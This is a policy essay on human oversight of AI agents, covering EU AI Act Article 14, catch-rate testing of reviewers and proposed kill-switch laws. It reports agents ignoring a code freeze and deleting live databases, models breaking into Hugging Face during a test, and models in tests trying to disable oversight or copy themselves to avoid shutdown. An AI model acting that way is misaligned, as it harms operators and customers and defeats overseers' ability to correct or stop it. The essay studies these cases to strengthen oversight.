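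People disagree about what counts as an error in some of the uses that Article 14 covers. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. From ten men and ten women, the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test. One more woman would have raised the figure to 100%. An overseer could reasonably decide that such a small difference doesn't show unfairness, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind them to the provider's threshold.

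The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, has warned that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic. Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act won't necessarily protect a company under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that a decision could count as automated even if the overseer had been properly warned about automation bias.

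### Why some agents may be unable to comply

Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes after release in ways the provider can't trace.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether it meets the requirements. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This works well enough for a software update, which happens on a known date, but an agent's behaviour may change gradually and without any update.

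A hiring agent might record which candidates managers liked and slowly start to favour similar ones. If the provider foresaw and tested this, the original assessment may still cover the agent. If the provider didn't foresee it and can't detect it, nobody can say whether the agent is still the system the provider assessed. The instructions given to the overseer may then describe limitations that no longer match the agent's behaviour.

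As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues propose saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing the agent when the difference passes a set threshold. They also want limits on the agent's powers to be enforced outside the model, because a model trained by reinforcement learning may have learned to evade oversight regardless of its instructions. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can read messages but can't send or delete them.

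Nannini and colleagues' conclusion covers fewer agents than it might seem to. A provider could avoid some of the problem by clearing a hiring agent's memory after each vacancy. They also describe the ban on untraceable agents as current law, but after the July amendments the high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027. Tracing an agent's behaviour also doesn't make its reviewer any better, so a provider could document every change and still rely on someone who misses most of the harmful actions.

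### What Singapore, California and New York require

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it. People should approve the agent's work at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, rather than at every step. Organisations should also check whether this oversight remains effective, since reviewers may get worse over time. But the framework is voluntary and sets no minimum catch rate.

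California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers of frontier models publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require human review of an agent's actions, but developers must explain how they deal with the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight mechanisms. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could cause mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

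New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, treats frontier developers' safety plans and incident reports similarly, and also doesn't require human review of individual actions. Neither state law therefore gives the false assurance of an approval prompt. But they also don't help a company whose agent deletes a customer database, because the damage would be far too small to count as catastrophic.

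### Should laws stop relying on approval of single actions?

There are reasons for this change besides reviewer fatigue. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She gains little from the agent if she approves every reply, but she may notice problems too late if she only looks at overall results.

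Some harms also don't appear in any single action. The agent might decline a student's meeting requests one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and a careful reviewer could approve every refusal even though together they leave the student with no supervision.

Baum and colleagues propose that the research leader write down her rules, priorities and reasons before the agent starts, and specify when it must ask her. She might write that supervision requests matter more than routine meetings and that unpublished drafts are confidential. Afterwards she would use the logs to compare the agent's conduct with her rules, then revise the rules.

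They argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14. Checking the logs against her rules would help her monitor the agent, and being able to revise those rules would support her power to override it. Writing the rules could also be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26, though it isn't settled whether detailed rules would change the system enough to make the deployer a provider.

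Setting rules in advance works only if the agent follows them. Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's freeze, and Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait for approval. Software can enforce a ban on sending drafts to outside addresses much more reliably than an instruction to treat students fairly. Baum and colleagues accept that the rules and logs can end up being just for show, and that current agents don't seem to meet their conditions. They think companies should delay high-risk uses when agents don't meet the conditions, but they leave open whether going ahead anyway would break Article 14.

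This is a philosophical proposal, and its supporters haven't shown that people who write rules prevent more harm than people who answer prompts. The evidence supports dropping routine approvals, which use up attention on harmless actions. It gives less reason to abolish approval for a few irreversible actions. A law could require providers to identify those actions and show that people can judge them.

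### Should regulators measure catch rates?

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check whether a company complies. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether the overseers detect and correctly override its errors.

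A checklist is easy to apply, but Anthropic's permission prompts might well have passed one, because they showed the command, came before the action and let the user refuse. Only the experiment showed that most people approved the dangerous commands. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies could defend almost any arrangement as compliant.

They worry mainly about the cost of experiments. Companies would need people who know how to run them, results from one workplace might not apply in another, and a new version of the system or a change of staff could make old results useless. They suggest combining experiments with checklists, for instance by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer.

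Planting known errors is the most direct experiment, but a reliable result requires planting many of them. If the law required a catch rate of 80% and a company's reviewers caught 24 of 30 planted errors, the company would just pass, yet the reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

The errors should also be rare, because people who keep finding them will stay more alert than they would at work. With one error in every 100 requests, a test with 30 errors needs 3,000 requests. The median review time for a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues was 16 seconds, and at that rate the test would take more than 13 hours. A large company could divide the work among 20 people, but a firm with one reviewer would struggle to repeat the test after every update.

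A single legal pass mark could also mislead, because safety depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful:

| Illustrative agent and reviewer | Harmful actions proposed per 10,000 | Catch rate | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone agent, good reviewer | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Reliable agent, poor reviewer | 1 | 13.6% | 0.9 |

The second combination is slightly safer, but only the first would pass an 80% test. Regulators should therefore look at the harm that gets past review as well as the catch rate, which fits Gaube and colleagues' definition of effectiveness. Regulators would also need to count wrongly refused actions, or a reviewer could pass by refusing everything.

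Planted errors test oversight better in some high-risk uses than in others. A tester can alter a hiring agent's summary so that it leaves out a required qualification, then see whether the recruiter notices. Planting an unfair shortlist is much harder when people disagree about what would make it unfair. A test could still show that a recruiter misses plain factual mistakes, which would be reason enough to doubt the safeguard.

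The draft EU standard has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause is promising, but its effect will depend on whether the final standard requires the test and what a company must do after a bad result. Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that European lawmakers and standards bodies would want to impose experiments on every high-risk system. A reasonable compromise would be to require experiments where a company relies on a person to stop serious or irreversible harm, and to publish the results. Buyers could then see how much protection the promised human review gives them.

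### Should providers carry more of the duty?

Providers are best placed to fix many causes of poor oversight. They can redesign an agent's prompts for all its users at once, while each deployer can only train its own staff. Hossain and colleagues found that showing reviewers more of the background made them approve far fewer unsafe requests. Providers can also run larger tests. Anthropic's test had 1,053 participants, far more than most employers could recruit.

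Article 14 already puts design duties on providers, so lawmakers could strengthen it without inventing a new kind of rule. They could require providers to enforce limits outside the model, test their prompts on people doing realistic work, and tell deployers how often reviewers missed errors.

Providers might respond by asking for approval more often. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that because the Act names only automation bias, it may encourage designs that make people reject too much. A cautious provider of an agent might add approval prompts so that it could later show that the user had a chance to refuse. People in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, so extra prompts could make the provider look more compliant while making its users less safe. A duty to test the prompts would help only if they appeared as often in the tests as they do in real use.

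An employer can give one person ten agents to supervise, however well each agent is designed. Deployers should keep responsibility for workload, staffing and what the agent can reach in their own systems, since the provider may know nothing about these. A provider could publish the conditions under which its tests gave good results, such as the number of requests per hour, and Article 26 already requires deployers to follow the instructions for use.

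These changes wouldn't apply to most coding agents unless lawmakers also widened the AI Act's scope. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software but deals only with cybersecurity. An agent that isn't high-risk and isn't part of a physical product therefore doesn't have to pass a general safety test before it goes on sale. Extending Article 14 to every coding agent would be excessive, since many work where they can't damage anything important. A narrower rule could apply to agents with access to live systems that other people depend on, whatever their official purpose.

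## What follows for laws that require a way to shut AI systems down?

Reviewing an AI system's actions can take hundreds of decisions a day, while stopping the system takes one. An official who orders one shutdown a year doesn't do so right after approving a long series of harmless requests, so the evidence on approval fatigue doesn't apply directly to laws that require an off switch.

Fatigue can still affect whoever has to notice the danger. Watching agents all day for a rare emergency takes at least as much patience as answering permission prompts.

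### What a safe shutdown depends on

Five things have to go right:

1. A person or monitoring software notices that the system is doing something dangerous.
2. Someone decides that the danger justifies the cost of a halt.
3. That person has the authority to order a halt, or can quickly reach someone who does.
4. The order stops the system.
5. The system ends in a safe state, without leaving half-finished work that causes new harm.

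Laws can require a shutdown capability, the tested technical and organisational ability to halt a model or agent on command. But even a switch that always works gives false assurance if nobody notices the danger. Suppose a company notices half of its dangerous incidents in time, and each of the other four steps needed to stop them, including the switch, works 90% of the time, independently of the rest. The company would safely stop about 33% of the incidents. A perfect switch would raise that to only 36%, but noticing 90% of the incidents would raise it to 59%.

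Alarms reduce the need for constant watching, but they can also tire the staff who respond to them. If monitoring software checks 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, the staff on duty will get 100 false alarms a day. They may start dismissing alarms as quickly as developers approve permission prompts.

Halting an AI system is also more complicated than flipping a switch. In *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, Wintermeier argues that the "kill switch" metaphor is seductive but hides how AI models work and how they get out of control. A company can stop running the model, but if an agent has already scheduled a program to delete old files every night, that program will keep running. A full halt may also require cancelling scheduled jobs and revoking the agent's passwords and access keys.

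What counts as a safe state depends on the agent's task. An agent that moves customer records to a new database might copy each batch and then delete the originals. Stopping it between those steps leaves harmless duplicates, but if it deletes the originals before saving the copies, stopping it between those steps destroys data.

A halt is easier to order if people can reverse it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), a paper on whether AI systems could have legal rights, distinguishes permanently deleting a system from suspending it and storing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and current state. Alexander and Simon think suspension might be enough for safety in almost every relevant scenario. It would also make a false alarm less damaging, since the company could restart the system after investigating.

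### How developers have stopped models so far

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough to limit the damage from an agent that works for hours, but it would have been too slow to stop PocketOS's agent, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face reported the breach a week before OpenAI announced that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI may have known earlier, so the week doesn't measure how long detection took. But in some other cases, agents hacked companies "undetected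 for months", according to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause shows that a developer can notice a problem and stop expensive work without a government order. It is weaker evidence about emergencies involving products, because the company was pausing its own research rather than cutting off customers.

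Customers did lose access in June, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Commerce Department had ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it shut the models down worldwide. They were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, according to Lawfare's October article on the government's de facto licensing of AI models.

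The withdrawal shows that a developer can stop a model that runs on servers it controls. It doesn't show that anyone can detect an emergency, because the government acted out of concern about what the models could do, not in response to an attack by them. Americans also lost access, although the order didn't target them. A switch that could block some users and not others would have helped only if Anthropic had known which users to block.

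Small Wars Journal summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. That makes a shutdown hard for customers to plan for. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity under a proposed US law. A company that depends on one model could prepare by testing whether another model can do the same work.

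### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to intervene or to interrupt the system. Overseers can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it halt "in a safe state".

The button is for people who oversee a single deployment. A bank employee could use it to stop the bank's credit-scoring agent, but not the underlying model for everyone else. This makes the decision to stop the agent easier, because the employee can see what the agent is doing and stopping it affects only the bank and its customers.

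Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. If an overseer stops a hiring agent after it has sent 40 of 100 rejections, a safe state might include a list of the applicants who have received one. An agent that monitors hospital patients can't safely stop without warning, so it might have to alert a nurse first.

"A similar procedure" is vague too. A provider might argue that letting users tell the agent to stop counts as one. That failed when Summer Yue tried it with OpenClaw, but the clause doesn't expressly rule it out.

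### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a US bill that would let the government shut down a model for everyone. It would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days after enactment to make rules for the largest AI companies.

A company would be covered if it operated an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offered it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

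The revenue test might leave out the newest models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so it might not count until 2028 unless DHS treated it as part of an older product. DHS could fix this, because the bill also requires it to update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

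The government could order a halt only after a "covered incident", which means one of these:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

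The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and DHS would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

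After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify its compliance. Preserving the weights and records would help people investigate and possibly restart the system, but it wouldn't repair work that a customer's agent had left unfinished.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. At the $20 million rate, a company with $500 million in revenue would owe the equivalent of all that revenue after 25 days.

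A clause near the end weakens these penalties. The bill doesn't count a failure as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency could argue that it owed nothing, as long as it repaired the switch in that time. The bill doesn't require regular tests, so the company might discover the defect only when the order arrived.

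Reporting could also be slow. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, while OpenAI says it needs about 35 seconds to stop a job. The bill also wouldn't make companies monitor their systems for incidents, though DHS might hear about one sooner from a victim or the press.

As of late November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

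### Would it have worked in the cases behind it?

The sponsors' argument is that no law currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervention. Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face breach and by Commerce's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. A dedicated law with a choice of responses and a right of appeal would certainly be an improvement on the June order. But it isn't clear that the bill would have applied to either case:

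| Case | Could DHS have ordered a halt? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Doubtful. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model |
| The government objects to two Anthropic models' hacking abilities | Not for the abilities alone. A covered incident must already have occurred |
| PocketOS's agent deletes a live database | Possibly, if the model was covered and the deletion counts as an unintended goal |

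Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face case, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers systems that companies offer to third parties. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that an environment a model has escaped wasn't controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply. Lawmakers could narrow the exclusion to incidents that stay inside the test.

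In the Anthropic case, Commerce could still use export controls, because the bill doesn't change them. The government would then have two ways to stop a model, and the older one, export controls, wouldn't require a covered incident.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object more generally to lawmakers' plans for kill switches. They consider it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

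The bill is clearest about who would decide, because it names the person. It is less clear about what DHS would stop, since an order could cover anything from one account to an entire model. That flexibility is useful, because cutting off every user of a model to deal with one faulty agent would be excessive.

The most serious objection concerns when the bill applies. The bill sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may be pursuing a goal nobody intended, and the bill doesn't clearly distinguish it from one that attacks a power grid. The requirement of a proportionate response should prevent absurd orders, but companies might still have to report many trivial mistakes, and serious reports could get lost among them.

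### California's proposals

California considered a shutdown requirement two years before Congress did. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required large developers to be able to fully shut down their models. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that several technology companies opposed the bill and that critics called its requirements "technically infeasible".

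Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he made a version of the false-assurance critique, saying that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The AI Kill Switch Act is open to the same objection, because it also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. Jackson notes that a 2025 expert report for California didn't mention a kill switch.

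Newsom changed his position after agents began breaking into companies' systems. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes Newsom's executive order of September 18 as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order asked for advice on whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an independent organisation continually verify that it works. Such a requirement would go further than the federal bill, which requires an audit only after DHS has ordered a halt.

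Under the resulting recommendations, released on November 18, companies would develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, adds that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

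The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. That could speed up the government's decision, but the government would still depend on the company noticing the incident.

Verification will be useful only if verifiers are willing to report bad results. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they keep getting work. The recommendations include letting state officials assign auditors, instead of having companies hire them, and letting the state revoke the licence of an auditor who isn't independent enough.

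None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on "real shutdown authority". Congress could limit what California does. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, would have barred states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, but hasn't published the text.

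### When should a shutdown begin?

A shutdown order needs a trigger, meaning the evidence that justifies it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises two triggers, California's "emergency" and the "serious and immediate danger" in another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, as matters of judgment that nobody can measure. It recommends that companies write down observable signs in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and name a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of response.

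Precise triggers make quick decisions easier, but they can miss a danger that nobody predicted. They also need different thresholds for different kinds of halt. In principle, a halt is worthwhile if:

chance of harm × size of the harm it would prevent > cost of halting

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an agent is about to cause $1 million in damage. Stopping it prevents an expected loss of $1,000, so a pause that costs $100 is worthwhile, but withdrawing the model from every customer, which might cost $50 million, is not.

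Companies could therefore let software pause a single agent at the first sign of trouble, much as trading systems switch themselves off, and let people decide whether to withdraw a whole model. The pause would give those people time to investigate. The software might not recognise a danger, so officials would still need the power to act on other evidence.

### What a drill should measure

Bureau of AI advises companies to document who can disable a system, how long it takes and what else stops working, and then to test what they have documented. It suggests starting with a discussion exercise, moving to live drills where feasible, and recording failures.

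A shutdown drill that begins with an order to stop the agent doesn't test whether staff would notice a problem and decide to act. A better drill would begin with a harmless imitation of a dangerous action, such as a test agent trying to reach a forbidden server, and only a few people would know about it in advance. The company would then measure how long staff took to notice, decide and stop the agent, and check whether the agent's scheduled programs had stopped too. Planting dangerous commands among permission prompts tests human oversight in a similar way.

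A few successful drills would prove little. If a switch works in all ten drills, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. After 52 successful weekly drills, the upper limit falls to about 6%. These figures assume that the drills resemble real emergencies, but a switch that works on one test agent might fail when thousands of customers are using the model.

Drills on live products would also interrupt customers. A company could limit the interruption by moving a small share of users to an earlier model for an hour, which would also test the backup. Regulators could require frequent drills inside the company and less frequent ones on live services. The federal bill would be much stronger if it required both kinds of drill and removed the 30-day grace period for switches that fail under an emergency order.

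### Copies that the developer can't stop

A developer can turn off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The final text of SB 1047 dealt with this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. That made compliance feasible but meant the duty didn't cover other copies.

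The AI Kill Switch Act directs DHS to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, but doesn't specify what a company should do about copies it has already released. Its emergency orders would go to the company, so they wouldn't stop other people from running the model on their own computers. If the aim is to be able to stop a dangerous model everywhere, the most important decision is whether to release its weights.

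A model might also escape. In controlled tests, some advanced models have tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown, according to a supporter's statement published by Lieu's office. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, describes a hypothetical system that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch should therefore use credentials that the model can't obtain or change. Companies would also have to protect the switch from people, since a hacker with access could cut off every customer at once.

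### Who relies on the switch, and who takes the blame?

Some supporters want the switch to make people more willing to use AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in a statement for Lieu's office that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers to release agents faster and sell them for higher-stakes work if they can shut them down.

This is reasonable if the brakes work. If a hospital adopts an agent because its maker can stop it in 35 seconds, but nobody would notice its mistakes for a week, the hospital has taken on a risk because of a switch that doesn't reduce that risk. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll shows that the idea is popular, but not that voters think a switch would be enough.

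Blame could fall on whoever is authorized to shut a system down. An employee who stops a popular model by mistake will immediately face angry customers, but if a halt prevents a disaster, nobody may ever know it did. This could make employees hesitate, much as judges may jail low-risk defendants because only a mistaken release attracts blame. A rule protecting employees who halt a system in good faith would help, as would letting them order a short pause without an executive's permission.

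After cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, the best-known incident so far, California's attorney general sued the company in November, according to Lost Coast Outpost. A shutdown law could give a developer in that position a new defence, which is that it had the required switch and the government never ordered it to use it. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that neither having a switch nor waiting for an order excuses a company from stopping a system it knows is causing harm.
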